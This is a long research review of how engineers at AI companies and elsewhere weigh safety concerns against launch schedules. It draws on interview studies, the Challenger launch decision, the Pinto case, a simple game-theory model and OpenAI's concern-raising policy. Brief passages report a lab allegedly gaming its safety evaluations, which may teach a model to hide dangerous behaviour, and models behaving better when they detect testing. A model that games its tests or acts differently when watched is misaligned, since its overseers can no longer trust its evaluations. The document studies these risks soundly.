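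The dissertation reports nine participants, but a table lists ten and another passage mentions eleven. All of these numbers are too small to show how many teams work in either way. The quotations are useful because they describe people who knew about a problem and shipped anyway, so better training in spotting bias would not have helped them.

For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. Practitioners said that lack of time, higher costs and companies' reluctance to pay for work on ethics were obstacles. Yet most survey respondents rated their own organisation's decision-making on responsible AI favourably.

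The sample may explain some of that contentment. Rani and colleagues recruited participants through industry contacts, online forums and referrals, and about half of the survey respondents worked in software development rather than AI. People who rarely have to delay an AI product on ethical grounds have little reason to complain about how their company handles such delays.

Ali and Christin (2023) found that colleagues mostly approved of AI ethics staff's goals, but the staff had trouble getting their issues prioritised in companies organised around product launches. Measures that might stall a launch or take too long were at risk of being neglected. Companies also rewarded frequent new products, while ethics staff had no comparable way to measure the harms they prevented.

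### Reframing, trading and finding allies

The best account of everyday tactics comes from Ahlawat and colleagues. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, most of them engineers, product managers or researchers. The interviewees could seldom order a product team to do anything. One scientist was called in to reduce the problems in a major product three months before it shipped and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

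Without authority, staff rely on persuasion, most often by describing a safety problem as another kind of problem. They tell the product team that a regulator will ask about it, that it is a defect like any other, or that it could become a scandal. These arguments work because the team already has reasons to care about compliance and quality. Persuading a team to act on a speculative harm is much harder. One participant complained that a case for ethics work could never match a promise to contribute 20% to a team's main target by the end of the quarter.

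*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of successful reframing. A machine-learning researcher was working on facial identification, which determines who is in a picture, and worried that others would use it for surveillance. He argued to management that the team was too understaffed to build it, and management agreed to his proposal for an easier project, facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

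Participants in both studies thought reframing worked, but it limits which problems get attention. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies rarely prioritised issues that fitted neither the legal argument nor the quality argument. Companies focused on issues covered by existing or likely regulation, flaws affecting many users, and crises. Deng and colleagues similarly found that practitioners in many studies worried that appeals to profit and reputation tended to produce surface-level compliance.

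Staff also adjust the safety work to fit the schedule. Four of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described negotiating over which fixes a product needed before launch, then spreading the others over the next few releases. Another had noticed that most product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end, so this participant concentrated on fixes a team could still add then and spent less time recommending slower ones, such as collecting new data.

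The OpenAI representative who arranged a fallback model before the GPT-4o launch made this kind of bargain. The product launches on time, and the safety staff get something definite in return. A deferred fix is less certain to happen, because the next release has a deadline too. Product teams in the study worked towards goals between two weeks and three months away, and ethics work that took longer or wasn't part of those goals was likely to be postponed repeatedly.

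Support from a senior leader can help engineers more than a good argument. Four participants said that sympathetic managers and executives had helped push for fixes even when product leaders wanted something else. Ten said that a leader's backing had brought their teams money, staff or larger projects. Participants considered this support effective but fragile, because it can disappear in a reorganisation or a recession. One said that the work of such teams could be "wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews.

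Many staff document the problem, hand over the results and move on. They have far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measuring it doesn't interfere with anyone's plans. One participant, whose team had built a fairness measure into the company's system for testing product changes, said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Twelve of the 26 participants knew little about how product teams made their final decisions.

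Some participants thought this was how it should be. They saw themselves as providers of information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh a fairness problem against cost and usefulness. They have a point, since a tester sees only some of the considerations in a launch. But a tester who never hears what happened after a warning can't learn which warnings work, and the company can point to the test as evidence of care even if nobody acted on it. A written record does let somebody else act. At companies with formal reviews, participants had seen senior leaders read such documents closely and ask about data that looked cherry-picked.

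### Refusing, changing teams and leaving

When persuasion fails, some engineers withdraw their work. In 2022, Widder and colleagues surveyed software engineers in many industries about any ethical concerns they had had and what they did next. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. People with a story to tell chose to take part, so the study can't show how common any course of action is. It is more useful for examining why similar efforts ended differently.

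One engineer in the study had one concern taken seriously and another dismissed. The first was about a problem he noticed in software for simulating construction cranes, at a time of several high-profile crane accidents. The company investigated enthusiastically and found a data entry error. The second arose when a client wanted him to round off the coordinates of properties, which he feared would wrongly deny some owners flood insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

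Widder and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how much of the company's business a concern calls into question. A bug is easiest to fix, because the company also wants the product to work. An intended feature is harder to change, and a whole product or business model is harder still. An interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because he would have been asking the founders to shut the company down.

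The clearest dispute over safety and speed in the study involved hospital software. A practitioner thought rushing out an update would endanger patients. He told a manager to write him up or fire him, because "I'm not going to put patients' lives at risk". Management stepped back and reassessed whether the update was necessary, so his refusal evidently had some effect, although a reassessment is a weaker response than a delay.

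Others asked for a different project. This protected their conscience and usually their job, but the work went on without them. "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it," one respondent wrote. Switching was easier for senior people and at companies with many projects. A few respondents resisted in secret by doing a task badly or pretending to have finished it. In safety work, that could leave colleagues relying on a test or safeguard that didn't work.

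Leaving had mixed results too. One participant turned down a contract and learned that the company had hired someone else. Another resigned after failing to limit the tracking of workers' locations, and later heard that the client had cancelled his project. Participants with savings or no dependants found it easier to take such risks. Those on employer-sponsored visas found it harder, because losing the job could mean leaving the country. Only one participant mentioned union organising, which he had been attempting alone.

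None of these studies tests one tactic against another, and the reports of success come from the people who used the tactics. In most of the successes, the company gave up little by agreeing. In the crane case, the company wanted to fix the software anyway, and facial verification was easier to build. The insurance client, by contrast, would have had to pay for extra checks. The main exception is the hospital case, where the engineer was willing to lose his job.

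### Do the findings apply to frontier labs?

Few of these studies include people at the companies that build the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they think speed and high stakes may produce different problems. Most of the papers they reviewed deal with predictive or traditional machine learning and don't focus specifically on generative AI. Research inside the labs would be difficult, because even at other companies researchers struggle to get access to the people doing the work.

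The finding about borrowed timelines probably does carry over, since OpenAI's GPT-4o testers also had to fit a date that others had set.

The tactics carry over less well. A fairness flaw often affects many users and shows up in ordinary data, so staff can present it as a product defect. Almost no customers will encounter a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and removing it may not increase sales. Putting off a fix until the next release is also much harder to justify if the harm could be irreversible. A safer compromise would be to launch without the dangerous feature.

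Testers at frontier labs can point to their company's safety framework, while a fairness specialist may have to persuade a product team to cooperate at all. How much this advantage helps depends on whether executives follow the framework when a launch is close, and studies of fairness work can't show whether they do.

In an early attempt to hear from lab staff directly, the US State Department commissioned a report from the company Gladstone AI, which spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described the results in TIME that March. One person at an unnamed lab worried about what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety", which came from a wish not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought their lab had too few measures to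 contain an AGI, although the lab believed one might arrive soon.

An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety evaluations. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, but this may only teach the model to hide the dangerous behaviour better.

The Gladstone report can't show how common the conflict was. Its more than 200 interviewees included experts from outside the labs, and Perrigo's article doesn't say how many employees shared any particular worry. Gladstone also chose which remarks to quote, and it was arguing for the government to act on what it saw as serious national security risks. According to Perrigo, the report named neither the employees nor their labs. It does show that some lab employees were already complaining about speed two months before the GPT-4o launch made such complaints public.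 Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the employees who confided in Gladstone feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

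## Why do engineers who see a risk give way to the schedule?

Interviews can establish that a worried engineer gave way, but they seldom record the argument that came before. One such argument, over the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, is on record almost line by line. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers advised NASA against launching the next morning, and their own managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned the main participants within weeks and published long extracts from their testimony.

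### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in segments in Utah. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, so the second could hold back the hot gas if the first failed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and the shuttle launched from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

NASA and Thiokol both knew that gas sometimes damaged the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. After a cold launch in January 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the used boosters. He recounts in *Pre-Disaster Background* that hot gas had blown past the primary seals in two joints. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on that flight, the lowest temperature so far. In July 1985, after damage to a secondary ring on another flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who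 ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, then waived it for six flights in a row.

The forecast low for the night before Challenger's launch was 18°F (-8°C). Thiokol's engineers raised the problem with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested warning more senior officials. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the Commission that he had heard only "some questions and issues", and that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

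The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that a second teleconference began at 8:45 pm, with 34 people in the three states. Boisjoly presented the main technical argument. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends the joint and opens a gap at the O-rings that seal it within a fraction of a second. A cold O-ring is harder and moves into place more slowly. Boisjoly compared the difference to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". According to the charts he reproduces in *Telecon Meeting*, the second ring, which was the backup, would very probably seal during the first 170 milliseconds and very probably would not after 330. If the cold delayed the first ring too long, the backup could fail as well.

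The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (-2°C) at launch, some 24°F colder than on any earlier flight. They had little evidence from such temperatures, and some of the evidence they had weakened their case. Someone on the call noted that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the leak on the coldest earlier flight had been much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get better data on cold rings since October.

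Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. Mulloy replied that nothing in the data changed the accepted case for flying. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection.

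Witnesses also remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy told the Commission that people had taken the remark out of context. As he saw it, Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and the rule could have grounded the shuttle until spring.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened seals on the table. Both engineers stopped when they saw that they weren't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then made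 the decision without the engineers.

At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had been urging the NASA managers in the room to delay, but not on the call. He told them he wouldn't want to have to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings.

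### Proving it safe, or proving it unsafe

Lund changed his vote in half an hour without any new test results. Asked why, he told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly against Marshall's doubts. That evening the roles switched, though he realised this only days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", he said, and Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail.

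The switch in the burden of proof decided the outcome because the evidence was inconclusive. NASA usually required a contractor to show that its hardware was safe in the cold before it could fly, but the engineers found themselves having to show that it was unsafe. The same charts that would have stopped the launch under the usual rule therefore allowed it. Boisjoly thinks Mulloy's own judgment that the data was inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch.

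The engineers could hardly have met the new standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's joints had held. A proof that the cold would make every seal fail would therefore have been wrong, even though the launch was a disaster. The engineers had good reason to fear a failure, but by the end of the evening that was no longer accepted as an argument against launching.

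Before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof seems to have shifted without anyone announcing it or even noticing. Marshall's managers questioned Thiokol's recommendation sharply, and Thiokol's people looked for proof to support it, as both always did. That habit was useful when the recommendation was to fly, but when the recommendation was to delay, it meant proving that the launch was unsafe. A tester at an AI company can end up in the same position if a product manager asks for proof that a model is dangerous. By contrast, when OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in 2026, it started from the finding that it could not rule out a critical hacking ability, so doubt counted against the launch.

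### Three accounts of the decision

The Rogers Commission blamed the decision process and the managers in it. It found that Marshall tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally when it should have reported them to higher management. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Four top officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched had he known, although hindsight may have influenced his answer.

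Vaughan started out with much the same view. She was looking for a case of an organisation breaking its own rules, and the Commission's report appeared to describe one, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But after reading the records in the National Archives, she concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, and that its causes dated from the years before the teleconference.

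Vaughan called her finding the normalisation of deviance, meaning that a group comes to accept repeated warning signs as normal. By her account, engineers did not expect any damage to the O-rings when the shuttle began flying. When they found some, they analysed it, decided that the second ring made it tolerable, and recommended flying again. That decision became the precedent for the next one. Each step looked small and reasonable, and nobody saw how much risk they had accepted in total.

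The warnings were also easy to misread at the time. Some were mixed, because flights with damage were followed by flights without any. Some were weak, such as the damage after the cold launch of January 1985, which the engineers blamed on a run of cold nights they thought unlikely to recur. Others became routine. By mid-1985 erosion appeared on every flight, and because the engineers had predicted it, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

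Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* explains why senior reviewers didn't break the pattern. They depended on the project teams for information, so at each review they passed along the judgement that the rings were an acceptable risk. She found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Boisjoly's account is the angriest. He calls the managers' private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" and blames "intense customer intimidation". He says Mason asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that nobody answered. He also says one line of Kilminster's written case for the launch was a lie, because it presented the managers' reasoning as an engineering assessment.

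The accounts conflict on whether anyone broke the rules. Vaughan says NASA's managers followed every rule for launch decisions, and Mulloy testified that the O-ring question belonged at his level because no launch criterion had been violated. Aldrich testified that the programme clearly required managers to report critical problems to him and to the levels above him. Mulloy and Aldrich may both have been sincere. If the managers had stopped seeing the O-rings as a critical problem, they would have seen nothing to report, which is roughly what Vaughan's theory predicts.

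Boisjoly and Vaughan also differ on how united the engineers were. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room made a statement in favour of launching. Vaughan found that some engineers had been in favour, but that the Commission called only opponents to testify. These claims can both be true, since people can agree with a decision without saying so. Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

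It is harder to tell how good the engineers' case was. Boisjoly calls it a sound technical recommendation. Vaughan says all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers. The charts set a limit of 53°F but included tests in which seals held at 30°F. Boisjoly explains that the 30°F tests used a solid metal block that couldn't flex as the real joint did. This is a good answer, but it also shows that the charts needed a lot of explaining.

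Boisjoly is the better witness to what people said in Utah, because he was there and wrote in his notebook that night that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. His account is weaker evidence of the managers' motives. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and he and Lund both remembered a calm discussion of the facts.

Vaughan is more convincing about the years of small steps than about the night itself. She argues that managers who thought the launch unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was for 40 to 50 degrees. But Thiokol's charts put the rings at only 38°F by 2 pm, so an afternoon launch would still have broken the engineers' limit. She describes angry Marshall managers intimidating the engineers, so she agrees with Boisjoly more than the word "mistake" suggests. She also thinks a hunch should have been enough to stop a launch,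 though never to justify one.

If the Commission is right, better managers and clearer reporting would have prevented much of the harm. But in Vaughan's account, conscientious people can cause the same harm while following their procedures.

### What hurry does

The charts were flawed partly because the engineers were rushing to meet a deadline they had set themselves. Vaughan explains that ground crews would begin fuelling the shuttle at about 12:30 am, and that draining the tank after a cancellation was slow and expensive. The engineers wanted a decision before fuelling began. They divided up the charts, and some wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data it was supposed to be based on.

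*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) suggests that hurry can also stop people from noticing an ethical problem. The experimenters asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students that they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

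Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Half the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded stranger. Students on their way to give that talk helped more often than the others, 53% against 29%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages come from only 40 students and imply very uneven groups, with about eight students who had time to spare and ten who were late. The 10% is therefore a single person. An error in assigning students to conditions made the groups uneven. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. The students also had only a few seconds to react to a stranger, while an engineer may have weeks to think about a flaw and is paid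 to look for it.

The study's explanation may apply to engineers better than its numbers do. Almost all the hurried students later recalled a man who might have needed help, but many hadn't realized this as they walked past him. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and they arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson point out that the experimenter was depending on these students to be on time, and they attribute their failure to stop to "Conflict, rather than callousness". An engineer who delays a launch also lets down colleagues who are waiting for the work.

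Research on ordinary software teams is closer to the situation of engineers at AI companies. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among the studies that measured results, nine found that time pressure, at least in moderation, made development more efficient, and two found the opposite. Nine found that pressure lowered quality. Three pointed the other way, but the effects in two of those were too weak to mean much.

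Time pressure seems to be most common in quality assurance, the stage that includes testing. In a survey of 226 people about code reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. In one set of company projects, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest, with pressure measured by the number of tasks running at once. An observer who spent 19 months at an internet start-up saw its leaders begin to ignore valid objections because they had come to value speed more than the quality of their decisions.

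Some findings in the review suggest that deadlines don't always silence people. In one experiment, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personally responsible for doing so. In another, they were less inclined to continue a failing project. Time pressure may do more to keep people from finding a problem than from reporting it. That would fit the case of Boisjoly, who spoke up despite being short of time.

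Short tests can also be efficient. Testers in one experiment found fewer defects under time pressure but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that a team could find about the same number of defects with 59% less effort by combining the work of several hurried testers. An AI company could reasonably cite this in defence of a one-week test with many people. But the experiment counted ordinary software defects, so its result may not apply to a rare dangerous behaviour that takes days of probing to bring out. None of the studies Kuutila and colleagues reviewed is about the safety of advanced AI models, and their results vary a lot with the task and with how the researchers measured pressure.

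### Getting used to warnings

The Thiokol engineers who objected had recognised the danger, but Dennis Gioia's account of the Ford Pinto is about failing to recognise one. Gioia was Ford's recall coordinator in the 1970s, and his job included reading field reports of failed parts and accidents. One file held reports of Pintos catching fire after being hit from behind. People at Ford later learned that crash tests suggested the car might have a fault that justified a recall.

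In *Pinto fires and personal ethics*, Gioia (1992) explains his own part through scripts, the mental routines people use to interpret what they see and decide how to respond. He compares the job to a fireman's because problems kept coming in. A recall coordinator needs a script because nobody could examine every file from first principles. He learns from the script what a recallable fault normally looks like, and he sets aside reports that don't match. He may never ask himself whether it is right to leave people driving the car, because scripts usually don't include that question.

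Bad character is a poor explanation for Gioia's conduct. Before he joined Ford, he thought that business treated society with disdain, and he wanted to help change that. Looking back, he considers his conduct legal and probably ethical by the standards of the time, but doubts that it was moral. According to the abstract of his article, most models of ethical decisions assume that people recognise a dilemma when they meet one, and Gioia questions that assumption.

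Gioia wrote as a professor of management, many years after the events, and he was explaining conduct he regretted. The theory that his job shaped his perception reflects better on him than the alternatives, although it requires him to admit that he missed what was in front of him. The theory also fits the interviews in which AI developers did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

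Gradual acceptance of risk would be easy to miss in AI testing. Suppose a model shows a small rate of some bad behaviour, the company releases it with a note in the system card, and no scandal follows. The next model's rate is slightly higher. The testers compare it with the last release, as usual, and find a modest change. After four releases the rate could be several times what the first team would have accepted, without anyone having decided to allow such a large increase. A limit written down in advance helps, provided the company doesn't revise it each time a model comes close.

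### Waiting for someone else to speak

When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the launch, an objection from one engineer in Utah might have been enough to stop it. According to Vaughan, people in Florida and Alabama had believed during the private discussion that NASA was about to cancel, and Marshall's top decision-maker was already listing people to call. The engineers in Utah didn't know this, and the people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected.

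The volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, is a simple game theory model of one part of this problem. For example, a group of engineers all see the same flaw. If at least one of them speaks up, the company fixes it and everyone in the group gains 1, but each engineer who speaks up loses 0.2. If nobody does, everyone gets 0. Each engineer wants the flaw fixed but would prefer that somebody else raise it.

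Let n be the number of engineers and q the chance that any one of them stays silent. Speaking brings a certain 1 - 0.2 = 0.8. Staying silent brings 1 unless all the others are silent too, so it is worth 1 - q^(n-1) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. This gives q^(n-1) = 0.2, and the chance that nobody speaks is then

q^n = 0.2^(n/(n-1)).

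The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real company.

| Engineers who see the flaw | Chance that a given engineer speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

Adding witnesses makes it more likely that everyone will stay silent, because each relies more on the others to speak up. The effect levels off, and when the personal downside of speaking up is 0.2, the chance of complete silence never exceeds 20%. That downside matters more than the size of the group. Halving it to 0.1 cuts the chance of silence among twenty engineers from 18% to 9%, while shrinking the group to five instead lowers it only to 13%.

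The calculation assumes that all the engineers have the same amount to lose and gain, that they choose at the same moment without talking to one another, and that a single warning always works. Real colleagues do talk, and they can agree in advance whose job it is to object. If that person reliably does so, the problem disappears. Warnings also fail, as they did before the Challenger launch, when Boisjoly and Thompson spoke up and were overruled. Boisjoly said he stopped because he believed managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, a reason the model leaves out. The model fits the others on the call better, though rank also kept some of them quiet.

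### Pay in unvested shares

Engineers at AI companies may risk money, among other things, by speaking up. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs in stages, often over four years. A hypothetical engineer with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would keep $750,000 and forfeit $1.25 million if she lost her job after eighteen months. Even a small chance of dismissal could weigh on her. If raising a concern carried a 5% chance of it, she would lose $62,500 on average.

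An engineer who owns shares in her company also has a stake in the launch. If investors expect a release in May, a delay may lower the value of her shares and her colleagues' shares. A disaster would lower it much further, so in principle shareholders should want careful testing. But a disaster is unlikely in any given month, and most of its victims would be outsiders. The delay is certain, and her colleagues will know who asked for it.

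Vested shares can make it easier for engineers to resist the schedule. Widder and colleagues heard in interviews that software engineers with savings found it easier to risk their jobs, and engineers who are already rich can object with less to fear. The pressure to give way should therefore be heaviest on people who joined recently and whose shares mostly haven't vested.

The idea that unvested shares discourage AI staff from raising concerns rests mostly on reasoning from incentives. Evidence that staff with more unvested shares raise fewer concerns is hard to find, and it would be hard to gather because people with large grants also tend to be more senior. The Challenger testimony is a reason not to overrate the idea, because Thiokol's managers gave way to an unhappy customer within half an hour and the witnesses explained this without mentioning their own shares.

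### "If we slow down, someone worse will win"

Engineers at AI companies also hear that keeping to the schedule is the responsible choice, because a careful company that falls behind will leave the field to careless ones. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026, and Coxon, the researcher who resigned from the company, described its staff as locked in a race.

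The careful version of the argument for keeping to the schedule is that somebody will build very capable AI soon, whatever any one company does, and that this company takes more precautions than the rivals that would replace it. Being at the front lets the company study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical, and influence governments, and it would lose that place if it delayed for long. A somewhat hasty launch by this company could therefore leave the world safer than a perfectly tested one that came too late to matter.

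Each of these steps is plausible, and together they can justify a good deal of haste, but they are a weaker reason to skip a particular week of testing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful company's launch carries a 1% risk of a serious accident after full testing and 1.5% if it skips the final week. The careless rival's launch would carry a 3% risk, and only one of the two models will come into wide use. If a week's delay were certain to lose the market to the rival, skipping the week would be safer. But if the delay has a 10% chance of losing the market, waiting carries an average risk of 1.2%, which is lower than the 1.5% from skipping. Skipping is safer only if that chance is above 25%. An engineer who accepts the general argument can still ask why anyone thinks the chance is that high for this launch.

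The main objection to this argument is that every competitor can make it. Staff at each company know their own precautions in detail but hear about their rivals' mostly through scandals, so they may sincerely believe that theirs is the careful company. If all the companies skip a week of safety work, none gains ground on the others and every launch is riskier. The argument also applies equally to the next safeguard, so it has no natural stopping point.

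One of the companies may really be more careful than the others, and the argument doesn't become false because others misuse it. But engineers can learn almost nothing from their company's confidence in the argument about whether it applies to them. They would need an outside comparison of the companies' precautions. They could also check whether their company supports rules that would slow every developer at once, since a company that hurries only because of its rivals should welcome such rules.

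In a dispute over a launch, the argument that the company must keep pace with its rivals can shift the burden of proof, much as Marshall's questions did. An engineer who asked for evidence that the model was safe now has to show that a delay won't put a worse company in charge of the technology, and a tester has no data on that.

### Where the comparison with Challenger fails

Boisjoly was worried about a known part with a known function. He could measure an O-ring's temperature and compare the soot from different flights, but he still couldn't quantify the risk for NASA. Many AI risks are much less well measured. Testers have no agreed unit for how readily a model deceives people, and a model that can detect it is being tested may behave better than it will after release. A company that demands proof of danger will therefore overrule its testers more often than NASA overruled Thiokol's engineers,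 and it will have less reason to think it has learned anything from doing so.

AI testers have some advantages over NASA's engineers. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the engineers got no readings from the O-rings in flight and had to wait for the boosters to come back. An AI company can run the same test thousands of times before releasing a model, without putting a crew at risk, and then watch how people use it.

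An AI company can also sometimes withdraw a release, whereas nobody could recall Challenger after ignition. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can switch it off, restrict it or go back to an older version, like the one OpenAI held in reserve for the GPT-4o launch. This is a fair reason to accept a shorter test when the possible harms are mild and quick to show up. But a company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model run, because other people will keep their copies. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with its help.

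Withdrawing a model also depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the model. Everyone watching Challenger knew within two minutes that the launch had failed. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, or helps one person with a weapon that takes a year to build, the company may have released two more models before anyone discovers the problem.

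## Do internal escalation channels and release reviews change decisions?

Most of the large AI companies now have a formal route for employees whose manager won't act on a safety concern. Some of these routes can bring the concern to someone who can delay the release, while others mainly record and acknowledge it. Readers can usually tell from a company's policy which kind it has, but not how well it works.

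### How a concern travels at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI believes the company has cut short the red-teaming of a model that launches in ten days. Her belief counts as an "AI Safety Concern" under the company's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026). The term covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include breaches of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards, and gaps in red-teaming or launch procedures. Interns and contractors can use the policy too.

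OpenAI would like an engineer with a safety concern about a launch to start by discussing it in ordinary conversations, because safety questions take a lot of context to settle. If that fails, or if she feels uncomfortable, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance manages. Compliance can use the line, introduced in April 2024, to ask her questions without learning who she is (OpenAI, 2026). If she tells her manager, OpenAI expects the manager to listen, take her seriously and "promptly escalate" the issue. OpenAI does not define "promptly" or tell the manager to hold the launch in the meantime.

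Compliance then reviews the concern with technical experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can decide not to escalate the concern. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Compliance checks who made a decision and what they knew, and leaves others to judge whether it was right. This is reasonable, because compliance officers are not well qualified to judge a biological weapons test, and a company that reopened a launch decision every time someone disagreed would release very little. But if an engineer's complaint is that well-informed executives have accepted too much risk, the review will probably find that they were entitled to do so.

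The policy does not let a report halt a release. A report can reach the board, which can reverse a decision to release, but it may not get there before launch day.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An update on day 30 would come nearly three weeks too late for the engineer. These deadlines apply only if Compliance classifies her report as misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's AI policies. Knowingly skipping a required test counts as misconduct. If the rules allowed a short test, her report is a safety concern, and OpenAI has no deadline for replying to those. Because its framework sets no minimum testing time, most complaints about rushed tests will be treated as safety concerns.

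OpenAI forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, including dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment such as isolation, and says it may dismiss people who retaliate. An engineer is protected as long as she reasonably believes her concern deserves more attention. But the definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a poor review can be hard to tell apart from a punishment. OpenAI also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but it doesn't promise the same to an engineer who refuses to work on a launch because it seems unsafe to her, if the launch breaks no rule.

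### What other companies promise

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares these policies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), staff scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, most of them drawn from international whistleblowing standards. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave a zero where they found no information. The table shows the five best-known developers.

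| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Of the other four companies, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored nothing.

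The four leading companies' written policies cover the conflict between safety and deadlines well. Each company got full marks on an item about protecting people who report poor risk management, which includes pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. The companies do much worse on what happens after someone makes a report.

The scores are rough. OpenAI's 6 for investigation depends heavily on full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but those deadlines apply to misconduct. Without those marks, the score would be about 2 for the concerns an engineer is most likely to have about a launch. But the institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though the Integrity Line appears to provide it.

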